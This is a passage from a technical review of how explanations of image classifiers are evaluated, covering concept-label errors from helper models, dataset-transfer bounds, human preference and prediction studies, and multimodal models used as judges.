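| Pictures in which at least one object has the concept, true labels | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
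| Visually very different pictures, true labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Task images, CLIP's labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 with a text encoder | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Task images, Grounding DINO's labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The trained final layer was at least 99% accurate in every row, so none of the problems would have shown up in class accuracy. With Grounding DINO's labels, the final layer was 100% accurate, while the true rule was barely more accurate than guessing.

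Random label noise did little harm, as expected, but CLIP's labels did a lot. Concept accuracy is hard to interpret here, though. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of colour, shape and texture, there must be at least ten concepts, and only three are true of any object. Always answering "absent" would then be right at least 70% of the time, more than the 56% with CLIP's labels. Yet the true rule, applied to the same concept scores, gave the right class 54% of the time, far above chance. The scores must often have been higher for the right colour, shape and texture than for the others, even though many were on the wrong side of the cut-off. The same probably happened in the second row, where concept accuracy was only 0.70 but the true rule almost always gave the right class.

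### Two unexplained results

Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the correlation between each helper's label errors and the network's features. Random flips produced almost no significant correlations, while all three helpers' errors were clearly related to particular features. They suggest using the average correlation to rank imperfect helpers. By this measure, Grounding DINO was best, with the lowest average of 0.142, followed by CLIP with 0.152 and DINOv3 with 0.155. The three rank in the opposite order by true-rule score.

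The differences in correlation are tiny, so the ranking may mean little. Correlation also misses part of what matters in the theory, because it ignores the size of the errors and subtracts their average before comparing them with the features. A helper that consistently outputs too few concepts can therefore look better than it is.

Grounding DINO did struggle to detect most of the concepts. A layer trained on labels that are nearly all "absent" would give almost every concept a low score. Most of these scores would be correct, which would help explain the high concept accuracy, but they wouldn't identify the class. This doesn't fully account for the 0.04. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, and those two concepts alone divide the 36 classes into four groups. Guessing a class within the correct group would be right 11% of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues don't explain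 why the true rule did worse than that.

The last column of the table is also puzzling. It gives the cosine between each learned concept direction and the one learned from true labels, where 1 means they are the same. With random label noise the cosine is only 0.02, although the concepts are 98% accurate. Schmalwasser and colleagues define the measure in their appendix but don't comment on these values.

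One possible explanation for the low cosines in the last four rows follows from the argument about random concepts. If the features lie in a small subspace, any part of a concept direction that points outside it has no effect on the scores. Two directions can then produce the same scores for every image and still be almost perpendicular. Training that starts from random weights could easily leave such parts in place. If so, the low cosines don't show whether the concepts are right, and comparing the scores would be a better test.

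### From shapes to photographs

Schmalwasser and colleagues blame Grounding DINO's missed detections on the difference between synthetic shapes and its training photographs, as Debole and colleagues do with Shapes3d. The Elements results therefore show that systematic errors can ruin a concept layer without affecting its class accuracy, but not how often this happens with photographs.

Some evidence suggests that the errors are systematic on photographs too. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the correlation analysis on 50 of CUB's concepts and again found that all three helpers' errors were significantly related to the network's features. When 40% of the labels were flipped at random, the number of significant correlations was no higher than expected by chance. But with thousands of photographs, even a weak correlation can be significant, so these results don't show how much the errors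 distort the concept scores.

The quality of labels on photographs also depends on how researchers use the foundation model that produces them. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues measured a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.97 for Grounding DINO at their chosen confidence threshold, while Debole and colleagues measured a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90.

A version of the true-rule test would be more informative than either figure. Researchers could train a final layer on CUB's human concept labels, then apply it to the scores of a concept layer trained on a helper's labels. They would first need to put the scores on the same scale as the human labels, so that a shifted cut-off didn't look like a wrong concept. If accuracy were then much lower than that of a final layer trained on those scores, the scores probably wouldn't measure the concepts they are named after.

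### Concepts learned from another dataset

Researchers can avoid a helper's label errors by learning the concepts from a dataset people have already labelled, such as Broden. But a concept layer trained on one kind of image may not work on another. Nicolson and colleagues give examples of how the training images shape what a concept direction represents. If all the examples of "striped" have their stripes on the left, the direction can represent stripes on the left. If two concepts usually appear together, a direction learned for one can represent both. In a study of skin cancer images, they found that the choice of images *without* the concept also made a large difference.

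Schmalwasser and colleagues use a bound from earlier research on transferring models between datasets. Let $J_{\text{task}}$ be the average absolute error of the concept scores on the task's images and $J_{\text{aux}}$ the same error on the other dataset. With high probability,

$$J_{\text{task}}\;\le\;J_{\text{aux}}+\tfrac12\,\hat d+\Omega+\lambda$$

- $\hat d$ measures how different the two datasets are. To estimate it, one trains a simple classifier to tell from the features which dataset an image comes from. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, then $\hat d\approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$.
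- $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of images and shrinks as the datasets grow.
- $\lambda$ is the combined error on both datasets of the single concept layer that does best on the two together.

If the classifier can't tell the datasets apart, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\hat d$ is zero. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, half of $\hat d$ is 0.8. The average error for a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees almost nothing. The bound is mainly useful for comparing datasets, because a developer can estimate $\hat d$ without concept labels for the task.

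On Elements, $\hat d$ had a correlation above 0.9 with the change in the concept layer's error between two sets of pictures. This includes comparisons of each set with itself, which make a high correlation easier to get because $\hat d$ and the change in error should both be close to zero. For CUB and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85, but it comes from only four comparisons, two of them between a dataset and itself.

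The setup with CUB and Broden probably made the problem worse. To imitate a developer who has no concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues took the examples of each concept from one dataset and the images without it from the other. With Broden and CUB, the concept layer could do well in training just by learning to tell the two datasets apart, without learning anything about beaks. Anyone who trains a concept layer this way risks similar errors, but taking both kinds of example from Broden might work better.

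Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat $\lambda$ as negligible because, they argue, a concept means the same thing in both datasets. This doesn't quite follow, since even if "striped" has one meaning, there may be no single linear layer that detects it in both abstract patterns and birds. The meanings also don't always match. To compare CUB with Broden, they reasonably paired "bill" with "beak", but they also paired "upperparts" with "body". A bird's body includes its belly, so a layer that detected "body" perfectly would still be wrong about "upperparts". $\hat d$ doesn't reflect this error because it is computed without the concept labels.

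## Human studies of the explanations

Most of the tests so far compare an explanation with labels or with the target model's scores. Researchers also show explanations to people. Some ask people which of several explanations they prefer, which measures plausibility. Others ask them whether a name fits a set of images, or to predict where in a new image the model will respond. The prediction task comes closest to testing faithfulness, because the answers are checked against the model's behaviour.

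### Which map people prefer

Sun and colleagues asked six graduate students in related fields to compare Explain Any Concept with seven other methods. For each of 200 photographs, three of the students saw the eight explanations in shuffled order and each picked the one they found "most understandable". At least two of the three agreed on 184 photographs, and on 137 of these they chose Explain Any Concept. DeepLIFT came second with 13.

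LIME had the best insertion score of the baselines, within 7 points of Explain Any Concept on both datasets, yet the students preferred it for only three photographs. They were evidently responding to something the insertion test doesn't measure. The count also makes the difference look larger than it is, because a method can be chosen for nearly every photograph even if everyone prefers it only slightly.

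Knab and colleagues recruited 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and another 28 near their research group. Participants saw LIME maps of 20 images, made with five kinds of segments, and were told to "Please arrange the provided images that best explain the concept [model's prediction]", from 1 for the least effective to 5 for the most. The last two columns of the table below come from tests on all 100 images.

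| Segments | Average rank (5 is best) | Times ranked best | Predictions changed by removing the explanation | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 4.16 | 1,042 | 72 | 1.12 |
| Felzenszwalb | 3.25 | 253 | 43 | 1.49 |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 150 | 39 | 0.81 |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 205 | 44 | 0.79 |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 90 | 33 | 1.57 |

People ranked five maps against each other, so SAM's average rank of 4.16 shows that its maps usually beat the others, but not whether they were good. The ranks also agree poorly with the deletion curve. People put Felzenszwalb second, although its area under that curve was nearly the worst, and Watershed fourth, although its area was the best.

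The instruction named the predicted class, so participants could follow it by choosing the map that showed an aeroplane most clearly. They didn't have to think about the classifier, and had no information about it beyond the label and the maps. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

A rating based only on the image, the label and the explanation cannot show whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier. A neat outline of a goldfinch gets the same rating whether the classifier relies on the bird or on a thistle in the image. Better segmentation or more fluent writing can therefore raise the rating without making the explanation more faithful.

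### Concepts that people can tell apart

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* introduces HU-MCD, a method that groups similar SAM segments from many images into concepts. Its human study compared HU-MCD with ACE, which groups superpixels, and MCD, which finds concepts in the classifier's feature maps without segmenting the image. Each of 41 participants saw a highlighted region and five groups of example regions, and had to say which group the region belonged to.

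Participants chose the correct group 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers call this "prediction accuracy", but the participants predicted how the method had grouped the regions, not what the classifier would do.

A separate test started with a hidden image and revealed the concepts in order of importance. ACE did little better than a random order, while MCD came close to HU-MCD. People matched regions to ACE's concepts more accurately than to MCD's, even though ACE's importance scores were less informative about the classifier. They called slightly more of MCD's concepts recognisable (50%, compared with 46% for ACE), but MCD's concepts for the same class looked too similar to tell apart easily. HU-MCD did well on both tests, so a method can use recognisable segments and still be faithful to the classifier.

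ACE and MCD differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in matching accuracy to the outlines. A direct test would be to move the edges of a saliency map to the nearest SAM outline, without querying the classifier, and have people rate both versions. If the rating rose while the deletion and insertion scores stayed the same, the outline would have caused the increase. The same design would work for text, with a language model rewriting a list of concepts as a polished paragraph. None of these three studies ran such an experiment.

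### Crowd ratings of neuron names

Raters who see only the images that activate a neuron most can't tell when its name is too broad. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people whether individual images show the named thing, then estimated the correlation between the answers and the neuron's activations across the whole image collection.

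Asking three raters about every image would cost about $600 per name and $108,000 for the comparison of naming methods that the team wanted to run. They reduced the total to $720, or about $4 per name.

Human ratings are also noisy. On Mechanical Turk, nine raters labelled each of 300 images for neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", and about 13% of their answers were wrong. Such errors matter most for rare concepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard and a neuron responds to exactly those 100. With one rater per image and a 13% error rate, raters would answer "yes" for 87 of the lizard images and for 1,287 of the others. The measured correlation would be about 0.21, although the correct value is 1. A majority vote of three raters whose errors are independent would raise it only to about 0.39.

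To reduce the cost, Oikarinen and colleagues show raters the most informative images more often. With $\bar a(x)$ for the neuron's activation on image $x$ and $\bar c(x)$ for SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, the chance of choosing an image is

$$q(x)\propto\big|\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)+0.001\big|$$

Each answer then gets a weight proportional to $1/q(x)$, which corrects for the uneven sampling. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than choosing images at random. If SigLIP misses some lizards, the estimate becomes noisier, but the weights keep it roughly right on average.

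Another fivefold saving comes from combining the answers with Bayes' rule. If $\alpha$ of $m$ raters say "yes", each with error rate $\eta$, and $\pi$ is the probability of the concept before anyone has answered, then

$$P(\text{present})=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}+(1-\pi)\,\eta^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}}$$

The researchers tried both setting $\pi$ to 0.01 for every image and taking it from SigLIP, and this choice can decide the result. If two of three raters say "yes", the probability is 6% with $\pi=0.01$ but 87% if SigLIP gives $\pi=0.5$. An evaluation that takes $\pi$ from SigLIP is no longer purely human, and no weighting corrects SigLIP's errors here.

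Linear Explanations produced the best names in the final comparison, beating methods based on large language models. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". One version learns from SigLIP's labels, so using SigLIP again in the evaluation could give that version an advantage.

### Predicting what activates a feature

People can also show that they understand a neuron by predicting its response to new images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images also activates it strongly. None of the modern models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

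However, people can score above chance on this test without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the original study, they had scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines from those scores puts the transformer ahead, by about 26 points to 23.

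Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that didn't ask participants to choose between images. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and selected the features that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet photographs. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps of where it responds. One group clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Another group described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

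The score for a click depends on the heat map of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a lower value than the map's average. Then

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $p_\mu$ is 0.7, a click on a pixel that exceeds 94% of the others scores 0.9. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a random click scores $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.4 here. The real chance level therefore varies and is probably lowest for features that respond to a small region.

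They scored each description by its CLIP similarity to crops from the nine photographs, where 0.19 is chance. They also measured how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were to each other. The table gives the results, with clicks on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training | Clicks | Same clicks, other heat maps | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
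| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the ordinary supervised model of the same size. With a different method of making the heat maps, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and CLIP and DINOv3 overtook ViT-S. The scores for descriptions rely on a version of CLIP that is also one of the six models tested, although six other encoders gave broadly similar results.

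Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to understand in models whose features respond to small regions. They think this may explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2. They attribute the gap between supervised and foundation models to foundation-style pretraining itself, but a simpler explanation is that training on class labels teaches a model categories that already have names.

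The autoencoders may also have contributed to the gap. They captured about 71% of the variation in the two supervised models' activations, 73% in CLIP's and 80% to 90% in the rest. Across the six models, the rank correlation between this share and the click score is about −0.77. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality can't explain the gap, because the supervised models had the worst reconstructions. But an autoencoder that leaves out more may leave out the parts that are hardest to understand, and six models are too few to settle the question.

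The study is a reason to consider an ordinary supervised transformer when building explanations from a model's own features. Among foundation models, it is a reason to choose CLIP or DINOv3 over SigLIP or DINOv2. It provides little evidence about CLIP as a helper model, because CLIP can be good at scoring images against the phrase "yellow belly" even if people can't name the features it uses.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they were worst at locating them and agreed least on what they were. The differences in confidence are small, but across the six models confidence was only weakly related to either measure of the descriptions. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

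Even the click task tests only whether people understand single features. A person might locate a "thistle" feature perfectly without knowing that the classifier uses it to recognise goldfinches. To test whether people understand the classifier's predictions, researchers could show them some explanations and then ask them to predict its label for a photograph of a goldfinch without a thistle. Comparing them with a control group that saw only the photographs and labels would show how much the explanations helped.

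### Models as judges

Since human studies are slow, some researchers try to predict how people would rate explanations. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) introduces PASTA, a benchmark that compares 20 explanation methods on four image datasets with concept labels and includes a score trained to reproduce human preferences. The paper plots this score against existing measures of faithfulness instead of merging the two, which is sensible because it makes attractive but unfaithful explanations easy to spot. An explanation method optimised for the human score alone would learn to produce whatever raters like, including neat outlines.

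Multimodal language models can replace untrained raters. Canizales and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether concepts were relevant to a class. Like a human rater, the model is given the class and the concepts but not the classifier's computation. Its answers may also depend on the order of the options, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's did, which would distort any comparison of two explanations shown in a fixed order.

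There is some evidence that automatic judges can agree with people. Colin and colleagues cite a later study by Zimmermann and colleagues, who replaced the participants in the two-image task with a measure of visual similarity and got scores that correlated with the human ones. That measure is much simpler than a multimodal language model, and people could partly solve the task by elimination. The agreement among CLIP-type encoders in Colin and colleagues' study is even weaker evidence, because it is only agreement between models.

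Researchers who want to use a multimodal model as a judge should measure how often it agrees with people about the same explanations, separately for preference, fit and prediction. The natural baseline is how often people agree with each other. In Sun and colleagues' study, at least two of three students chose the same explanation for 92% of the photographs, compared with 34% if they had picked at random.

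High agreement between the model and the raters would only show that the model can replace them. Researchers could test whether the model or the raters can detect an unfaithful explanation by pairing half of the photographs with explanations computed for a different classifier that gives the same label for a different reason. If the ratings are no lower for that half, they measure only plausibility.
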